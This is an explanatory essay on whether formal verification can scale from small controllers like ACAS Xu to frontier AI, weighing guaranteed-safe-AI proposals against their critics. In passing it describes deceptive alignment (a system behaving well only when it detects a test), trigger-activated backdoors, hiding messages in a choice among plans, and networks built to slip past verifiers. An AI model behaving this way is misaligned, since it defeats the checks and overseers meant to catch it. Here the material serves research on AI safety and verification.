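# Prospects for scaling formal verification from small reinforcement learning controllers to frontier AI systems

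## What a formal proof says about an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Researchers developed it for conventional hardware and software and later extended it to neural networks. It now works on small networks, including small controllers (networks that steer a physical system) trained by reinforcement learning. Some researchers want to base the safety of frontier AI systems on proofs. These systems consist of the most capable general-purpose models, together with the software, tools and hardware through which they act. Can formal verification scale that far, and if it cannot cover a whole system, which parts could it cover?

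Researchers in this field often use an aircraft collision avoidance advisor as a test case. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such advisors as the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, most active in the final minute before a potential collision. The ACAS X family of advisors includes ACAS Xu, a version for drones that recommends turns. Its designers stored the recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained an early prototype of 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

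A neural network is a function built from layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. The ACAS Xu networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and outputs five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

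### Tests on samples and proofs over sets

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously and each simulation checks only one encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, measured how much such testing can miss by running the prototype through a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, with perfect sensors and aircraft that followed commands perfectly. A batch produced about 17 near-collisions on average when the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. That is roughly seven cases in 150 million runs, and in none of them was the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. Bak and Tran's systematic search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

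A proof deals with the whole set of inputs together. Take a toy network with one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum. Suppose someone wants to know that for every x between −1 and 1 the output lies between 0 and 1. Trying a thousand values of x yields a thousand facts and no general conclusion. The proof needs two cases. If x is zero or more, the second node gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first node gives 0 and the output is −x. Either way the output stays in range, and the argument has covered infinitely many inputs. (With n ReLU nodes there can be up to 2ⁿ such cases, which is why network size matters so much.)

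The requirement in this example is a specification: a requirement written in a mathematical language. For a network N, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. The verification problem is then to establish

for every x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(N(x)) holds,

or to produce a counterexample, an x for which it fails.

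In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten specifications of this form on the ACAS Xu networks, using a verifier they had written for the purpose. The results cover most of the possible outcomes. They proved several properties outright. On one, which ruled out strong turns when the aircraft were far apart vertically, the verifier ran out of time. On another it found a real fault, an input where a network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. A requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the requirement was wrong.

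A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless, so researchers want as much completeness as is practical.

A proof produced by a mathematically sound method can still be wrong if there is an error in its trusted base, which consists of the checker, the specification, the assumptions and the hardware. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it lost this guarantee because of rounding errors. Rounding also affects the network itself when it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a computer working in standard double precision can get 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ and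 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, because it rounds after each step. Verifiers analyse an ideal network that uses exact numbers, while the deployed network adds in an order that depends on the hardware and software. The researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision of arithmetic would trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. Because these were deliberate attacks, they are little evidence of how often networks not built to deceive go wrong in this way, but they show that a correct proof about the ideal network can be false of the running one.

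### Policies and environments

An advisor acts repeatedly, and each turn changes the encounter it will face a second later. The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward R(s, a), and probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the environment is whatever responds to the actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward over time.

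For collision avoidance the state is the geometry of the encounter plus the previous advisory, and the reward penalises near-collisions and needless alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source advisors modelled on early ACAS X designs, and they spell out the calculation. A computer starts every value Q(s, a) at zero and keeps applying the update

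Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum runs over next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. The policy picks the action with the highest Q. (The ACAS Xu networks use the opposite sign, hence the lowest score.) Strictly speaking this is planning with known probabilities rather than learning by trial and error. The end product is the same kind of object, though, a network that maps states to actions, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, count ACAS among the reinforcement learning benchmarks.

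### Three targets of proof

People often use "verified AI" without distinguishing three things a proof can be about: a network alone, the closed loop of a policy and its environment, and ordinary software.

A typical question about the network alone is whether it will ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead. Katz and colleagues defined this case exactly in a specification they labelled φ₃. It covers all inputs where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and pointing almost directly back at the drone. The other aircraft must be flying at 960 feet per second or more, and the drone at 980 or more. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the 45 networks in a little under eight hours of computing. The specification excludes the other three networks, which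 handle encounters where the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching the same altitude.

That proof covers a single run of the network and does not model the aircraft. Whether the drone stays clear of the intruder depends on the closed loop, in which the network's output turns the drone, the turn changes the next input, and the cycle repeats for minutes. A specification for this loop has to include time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the temporal logics that researchers use for this, which have operators such as "always" and "eventually". Here the requirement would be "always, the two aircraft are not in a near-collision".

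Bak and Tran tried to prove that the prototype networks prevent near-collisions, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They worked backwards from every such state to check whether an encounter that began outside the system's range could reach it. They usually found a counterexample within a minute of computing. In one, the drone had already moved off the intruder's path, and the network's advice turned it back into that path. So φ₃ holds for these networks even though the system still permits near-collisions. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still reach an unsafe state as small errors build up.

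The remaining target is software. NASA's DAIDALUS, which helps remote pilots of drones keep their distance, is conventional code with no neural network. It relies on NASA's mathematical definition of "well clear", which two aircraft meet when certain distance and time variables stay outside fixed thresholds. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues specified the algorithms mathematically, proved them correct in an interactive theorem prover, and then checked the actual program against the formal models. According to NASA, the aviation standard for detect-and-avoid equipment on drones includes DAIDALUS in an appendix.

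Software can also monitor a component that nobody has verified. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) deals with monitors, small programs that watch a running system and raise an alarm when it breaks a rule, for example when an aircraft leaves its authorised airspace. An engineer writes the rule in a compact language and a compiler turns it into C code. The team's tool proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the rule on every possible stream of inputs. While building the tool, they found that the compiled code gave the sign of zero as 1 where the rule language gave 0, an error that testing could easily miss. The team distinguishes verification, which checks that the code matches the rule, from validation, which checks that the rule is the one people wanted. Their proof covers only verification.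 It would be equally valid if a language model had written the C code, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

### Every guarantee has an "if"

All of these results show that a property holds if the model of the world and the assumptions hold. Those conditions can be demanding. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their climb-and-descend advisor avoids near-collisions for all time, calling the system "guaranteed safe assuming the dynamical model constraints hold". They then loosened the constraints to find where the proof would fail. It still held when they widened the range of the pilot's possible accelerations by 5 feet per second squared in each direction, but failed at 6. It also failed when they let the pilot respond up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice. Forbidding a second reversal fixed this. For their turning advisor, the proof failed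 when they allowed a position error of up to 5 percent.

The world model in these proofs was narrower than the one the designers had used to build the advisor. For example, the design model let the other aircraft change its climb rate, while the proof assumed it flew level. A design weighs unlikely events by their probability, but a worst-case proof fails if a near-collision is possible at all, so the modeller has to exclude extreme behaviour by assumption or give up the proof. Some of these exclusions are unavoidable, because an intruder as manoeuvrable as one's own aircraft can chase it down, and the method then can't guarantee anything.

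A failed proof does not necessarily show that the system is unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer used an abstraction, a simpler model that covers every behaviour of the original and possibly more, so the near-collisions they found in it might be impossible in the system itself. Bak and Tran replayed their counterexamples on the original networks, so their negative result is firm. They also proved safety with the drone restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before the network runs.

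### The parts of a frontier AI system

The ACAS Xu prototype has few parts. A frontier system has many, and "proving the AI safe" could refer to any of them.

| Part | What it is | A property someone might want to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that fix what the model computes | No input in a given set leads to a forbidden output |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model | The program computes the function that the weights define |
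| Filters | Programs, often networks themselves, that screen inputs and outputs | Nothing matching a written rule gets through |
| Tool permissions | Rules on which files, accounts and services the model can use | No sequence of requests gains access that the rules forbid |
| Sandbox | The closed-off environment in which the model's code runs | Code inside cannot read or change anything outside |
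| Hardware | Chips, memory and the links between them | The chip executes its instructions as documented |
| Outputs | The text, code and actions that the model produces | A given program meets its specification |

Questions about the weights concern a network alone and have the same form as φ₃. Inference code, permissions and sandboxes are software, closer to DAIDALUS. No row covers the closed loop, because the environment of a general-purpose model includes its users, other people's computers and whatever its actions touch, and nobody has equations for these like the ones for a turning aircraft. Even for much simpler controllers, Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop or a whole range of possible environments.

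Researchers fall into three camps on how much formal proofs can establish about AI systems. Advocates of a programme called guaranteed safe AI hold that a powerful system should act only when a checked proof shows that the action is safe, relative to an explicit model of the world. Sceptics hold that such proofs will not scale to frontier systems, because the networks are too large and nobody can specify the world, or what counts as harm, accurately enough. A third camp would verify the software around the AI model and the code it writes, but not the model itself.

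## The case for requiring proofs of safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that several of them had been developing separately. The group of seventeen includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped write Reluplex. They point out that makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. They think AI developers should have to do the same above some threshold of risk or capability.

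Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests cannot rule out failures that are rare or that someone has hidden.
2. A system more capable than its examiners may behave well only while they are examining it.
3. A simple program can check a proof, however clever the proof's author.
4. People can write down the safety requirement, and the relevant part of the world, accurately enough for a proof to be worth having.

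The case for requiring proofs of safety is that people can use an AI they do not trust to produce results they do trust, and that they should insist on doing so for dangerous systems.

Many critics accept the first three premises and attack the fourth.

### Why tests are not enough

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the usual evaluation of a frontier model. Testers choose a finite set of prompts, sample the model's answers, and estimate what share of them is unsafe. If the share is below some threshold, the company releases the model. This method can reveal real problems, but testers learn little from a good result about prompts outside the set, and users will write plenty of those. Users also build software that calls a model repeatedly, which adds conditions that no tester has tried. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, leaves the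 same gap and takes more labour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Even under ideal conditions, it takes a lot of testing to estimate how often rare failures happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of driving without an intervention probably means a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The 95 percent upper confidence limit after such a test is about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

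The faults behind the rare near-collisions in the ACAS Xu simulations arose unintentionally during training, but someone with access to a model can also plant a fault on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. Backdoors can be cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

The second premise is that testers can't rule out a system that can tell a test from real use, even if such a system is unlikely. Testers assume that test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet later. In what researchers call deceptive alignment, a system looks for features that occur only in tests and behaves well when it finds them. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because the system would behave well in those tests too.

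Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can improve. For instance, two detectors that each miss one attack in n will together miss one in n², provided that their errors are independent. But they think safety will have to rely more on theory, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The analogy is a good argument for theory over trial and error but a weaker one for formal proof, because engineers made bridges safe with approximate models and generous margins.

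### Trusted results from an untrusted author

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding one can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is mechanical. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to inspect, and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People don't have to understand the proof or know anything about the AI that wrote it, because the checker's result depends only on the string, even if a deceptive superintelligence wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

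Proofs may also make better training signals than tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple notes that a model can learn to satisfy particular test cases without solving the problem. This is much harder when the model has to prove its program correct for every case.

If many plans meet the specification, a hostile AI could still hide a message in its choice among them. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposes in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) that the gatekeeper also require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so the specification would need tie-breaking rules to single one out. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information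 the choice can carry.

### World model, specification and verifier

A checker can verify only a precise statement, and "this system will not hurt anyone" is not precise. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build their definition from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model allows a specification to cover outcomes such as a near-collision, rather than only relating inputs to outputs, as φ₃ did for ACAS Xu.

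Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too much. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. A guarantee can be either a proof of zero risk or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

For each component the paper has a ladder of approaches, ordered by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

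| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Random tests from templates |
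| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify fundamental physics | Logical formulas with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from human-audited parts | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
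| 7 | | Complete encoding of everything people might want | The same, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier ladder give the strong guarantees the group wants, and the familiar kinds of testing and red-teaming are at levels 1 to 5. But a high level doesn't by itself make a guarantee useful. The proof of φ₃ arguably reaches level 9 for its verifier and level 5 for its world model, since it holds whatever the other aircraft does next. It still didn't prevent near-collisions, because its specification was narrow, at level 3.

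A safety proof for one system can combine strict models of its sensors with looser models of the people around it. The looser models can list a range of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them, so nobody has to predict exactly what those people will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to adjust a proof's safety guarantee when the model might be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. One remedy they propose is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal.

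Proponents of requiring safety proofs have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens where the model is less reliable. Second, many of the scenarios that worry people involve an AI carrying out elaborate plans, which work only if the world is predictable enough for the AI to model. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people inspect them. The third reply seems stronger than the second, because people may be unable to read an AI's own model of the world.

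### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

The main attempt to build such a system was the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme aimed for the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to show in at least one narrow domain that an AI system with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations. Electricity grids were a leading candidate. Scientists understand them well, and much of the difficulty comes from the number of components.

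His workflow would apply to a grid roughly like this:

1. Engineers describe the grid in a formal modelling language, while AI assistants propose additions from scientific papers and measurements. The description covers generators, lines and storage, and the range of demand, weather and faults to expect. People review every change.
2. The people affected agree on what counts as unsafe and how much risk to accept. One specification in Dalrymple's plan requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.
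3. Developers turn a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify, for instance by training a smaller network to imitate it. Another AI searches for a proof of the safety statement.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof. If the search finds a counterexample instead, developers add it to the controller's training.
5. People decide whether to deploy the controller. Once it is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm if they diverge.

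The statement to prove in step 3 has the form

for every starting condition C in the set I, P(the grid becomes unsafe, given C) ≤ p percent.

A safety proof covers every condition in a specified set, even an infinite one, whereas an ordinary evaluation estimates an average over the prompts that testers happened to choose.

Dalrymple's plan also includes a version that checks each action during operation. Suppose the AI proposes to drain a large battery to meet the evening peak. The verifier has to establish that a simple backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it succeeds in time, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes over. The backup can be slow and expensive to run, as long as it is provably safe. The guarantee for the whole system then follows by induction: the backup can rescue the grid at the start, and each approved action leaves the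 grid in a state from which the backup can rescue it. (If the verifier establishes only that a rescue is very likely, the small risks add up over time.)

In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers would have reason to agree to safe uses of this kind if those uses could deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI and could make the world resilient to rogue AI within 15 years. ARIA has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this workflow and turned towards tools for verifying software.

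### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim in September 2023, eight months before the joint paper, that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence. Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. They wanted to extend this requirement to hardware, with worldwide rules under which powerful chips would run only code that carries such a proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before doing anything, so the plot could fail at any stage.

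One argument for requiring proofs of safety begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement is true in every situation a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it.

That is right, but "no proof exists" is a much stronger claim than "nobody has found a proof". The proofs that a system is safe might all be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone writing out the proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. Their case therefore depends more on this reply than on Gödel. The reply concerns how people could know that they are safe, and it leaves open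 that other methods might in fact keep them safe.

The 2024 paper, which both men co-wrote, is more cautious. Its abstract argues that guaranteed safe AI is necessary, but its discussion section grants that the approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Researchers might instead extract a readable policy from a network and prove properties of that policy directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world model will often be simpler than the policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy, but they call this an empirical question. They also recommend combining several methods, including ordinary testing.

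### Proofs about weights, actions or code

Critics often object that nobody can prove anything useful about a network with billions of weights. This objection matters more for some versions of the proposal than for others.

The main form of ARIA's original workflow requires a proof about how a trained network, the controller from step 3, behaves in closed loop with the grid. Developers have adapted this controller to make verification easier. The version that checks each action requires a verified backup controller and a world model good enough to predict what each action will do, but no proof about the weights of the AI that proposes the actions. The 2024 paper allows both versions and says that a guarantee can hold even if the AI remains uninterpretable.

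Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid deploying neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that networks are unusually good at learning, but that once a network has discovered an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. AI would write that code, or other tools would extract it from the network. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) illustrates the plan with a rocket. If Bengio invented a new way to fly one, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him in the cockpit. The plan depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with the network's intelligence, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

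Commenting on Ammann's reply to critics, Omohundro agreed that proofs about the weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models, are unlikely to be practical, which he said is why both papers focus on gatekeepers. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said the aim is to treat the AI "kind of like uranium" and keep it in a containment vessel, rather than to prove it safe. Only software and small single-purpose networks would leave the vessel, each with a proof. He has given up on the world agreeing to use AI only in this way and has moved to a different research agenda. Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, still wants to cover neural controllers. In her 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, she acknowledges that directly proving a property of a network running a power grid may be intractable. She proposes that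 AI should instead learn a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the property and is much easier to check than to find.

None of these versions covers everything people do with AI. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other domains with solid science behind them. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with provably unique answers could eventually account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP, which would still leave out most of the economy.

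## The case that proofs will not reach frontier systems

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that a small program can check a proof, whoever wrote it, but they doubt that anyone can state something about the physical world that is both precise enough to prove and worth proving. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this argument at length against both of the advocates' main papers. Ammann answers it point by point in her reply to critics and considers it one of the two most substantive critiques she knows of.

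### Symbols and the physical world

Dickson's main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even the computer's transistors. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

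He expects the gap to be wider for AI, because the relevant part of the world includes people. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because nobody knows in advance where a chatbot's answer will end up or whose mind to simulate.

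Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. Omohundro, commenting under Dickson's essay, gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx. Its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so we know without simulating it that the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Another commenter answers that complex networks are unlikely to have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agrees that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thinks people could still prove limits on it.

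Ammann tries to find such a limit for viruses. Researchers would take every protein a virus codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair lets the virus in. Each model would need to cover only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the scheme she builds on it is too hard for current capabilities. The test also checks for "cannot enter a human cell", which is a narrower property than "harmless". It would not cover one of Dickson's examples, a sequence that someone inserts directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

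Dickson says the advocates want failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé objected in the comments that the 2024 paper asks only for a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that a 1 percent chance of producing a bioweapon is still too high when people are trying to misuse the machine. Such a bound is useful for weather and equipment faults in an electricity grid, but less so for attackers, because they search for weaknesses. Omohundro distrusts tests for the same reason.

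Attackers are also a problem for safety proofs. Omohundro proposes encoding engineers' rules for safe bridges in Lean, software for writing and checking proofs, so that anyone could verify that a design follows them. A critic in the thread replied that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that the rules would have to improve.

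A similar problem arises when everything is digital. Another commenter, who likes proof-carrying code, thinks it realistic to prove that a program has no buffer overflows or never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. That proof would have to cover every way the rest of the internet can break. An AI agent with internet access needs this kind of guarantee, and I know of no reply in the thread that supplies one.

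### The argument from missing precedents

DNA synthesisers come with no proof that they cannot make smallpox, and drones come with no proof that they cannot crash. Dickson points out that such proofs would be worth a lot of money even without any new risk from AI. He reasons that if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind.

A commenter under the essay offered ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, as a precedent. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the commenter said such work had been slow to spread beyond aerospace because of cost and lack of awareness. A reader of the 2015 paper replied that it covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft follow the system's advice and do not break down. Whether ACAS X is a precedent depends on what counts as a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues define guarantees relative to a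 model, so ACAS X qualifies, while Dickson would call it a guarantee about an approximation.

Even in chip design, engineers formally verify only small parts of a chip and rely on randomised simulation for the whole, according to a commenter familiar with the field. Chips should be an easier case than frontier AI, since designers work with discrete zeros and ones and mistakes are expensive to fix after manufacture. In one project, proving that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. Omohundro replied that these tools rely on brute-force search, whereas engineers already have an informal argument for why a design works. A formal proof is typically four to ten times as long as the informal version, and he expects AI to write it easily.

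The missing proofs are good evidence that buyers would not pay what proofs cost when people write them, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does the work. Dickson grants that AI will help with proving, but he thinks the main obstacles are modelling and specification. Human experts have spent millions of hours on those, and he doubts that even several orders of magnitude more expert-level AI workers would transform them. He thinks only superintelligence might, and that by then it would be too late. This is the weakest part of his case, because slow progress by people is little evidence of what vast numbers of tireless experts could do.

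Advocates can also find precedents by narrowing what they set out to prove. Omohundro says he never meant that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. In his scheme, a biosafety board would approve and sign sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing unsigned. Dickson had taken the proposal to require proof that the DNA itself is safe. His reading was reasonable, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that design AI "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans", though another commenter accused him of attacking a straw man.

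Researchers have since applied formal methods to this narrower problem. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) presents the first formal analysis of the two main protocols in SecureDNA, which lets laboratories screen synthesis orders for known hazards. The analysis found an attack that bypasses the system's limit on the number of requests. The analysis covers the messages that computers exchange, not the biology.

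Dickson also worries that a buyer cannot tell whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann would address this with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the guarantee would then depend on those working correctly too.

### Two sceptics with different reasons

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof is irrelevant to the real model if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Hatfield-Dodds writes from a background in machine learning safety and software testing. He maintains a widely used testing library and turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper.

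Advocates answer that a gatekeeper needs no proof about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers asked directly which threats worry them and how to prevent them. He likes the idea of AI writing verified software, but he doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks it does best. He also does not think that AI would remain a mere tool, because anyone can ask it for the best next action, carry the action out, and repeat.

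In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates defend the feasibility of verification by citing well-understood, closed domains, but defend its importance by citing the dangers of AI in general. That is a fair criticism, though the two arguments often come from different advocates. Ammann's best answer is that verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. That goes too far, because a monitor checks the assumptions behind the guarantee.

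Mike Dodds has almost the opposite worry, that a good specification may not exist. He moved from academic formal methods research to Galois, a contract research company, and his talk *Proofs in the Wild* (2024) lists parsers, cryptography and protocols among the things he has worked on proofs for. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he describes proof as "merely expensive" once there is a good specification. If aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified GCC, a large compiler, within a year, Dodds thinks enough mathematicians with enough money could do it, because people know what a compiler should do. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody would know what to prove.

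Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format. Each PDF reader tries to repair faulty files in its own way, so for most files in a large collection nobody can say whether they are valid. The finished specification did not match existing readers or settle how readers should behave. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Dodds expects people to verify every compiler and operating system kernel quickly and then get stuck on software that is hard to specify.

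A much faster verifier would therefore resolve one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections but none of Dodds's. Dodds's doubts apply even to software without neural networks, while Dickson's arise when software interacts with the physical world.

### What undecidability rules out

Some sceptics argue that mathematics rules out verified AI, usually citing Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

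The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could sort all programs into safe and unsafe, where a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe. To find out whether a program M stops on input i, one could write a new program that silently runs M on i and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on i, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

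This rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that ignores its input and prints 0 will never print 1. A sound verifier can also handle many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest, and developers can then choose to run only programs that come with a proof. Omohundro responds to the halting problem objection by arguing that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software if they design their own to be verifiable.

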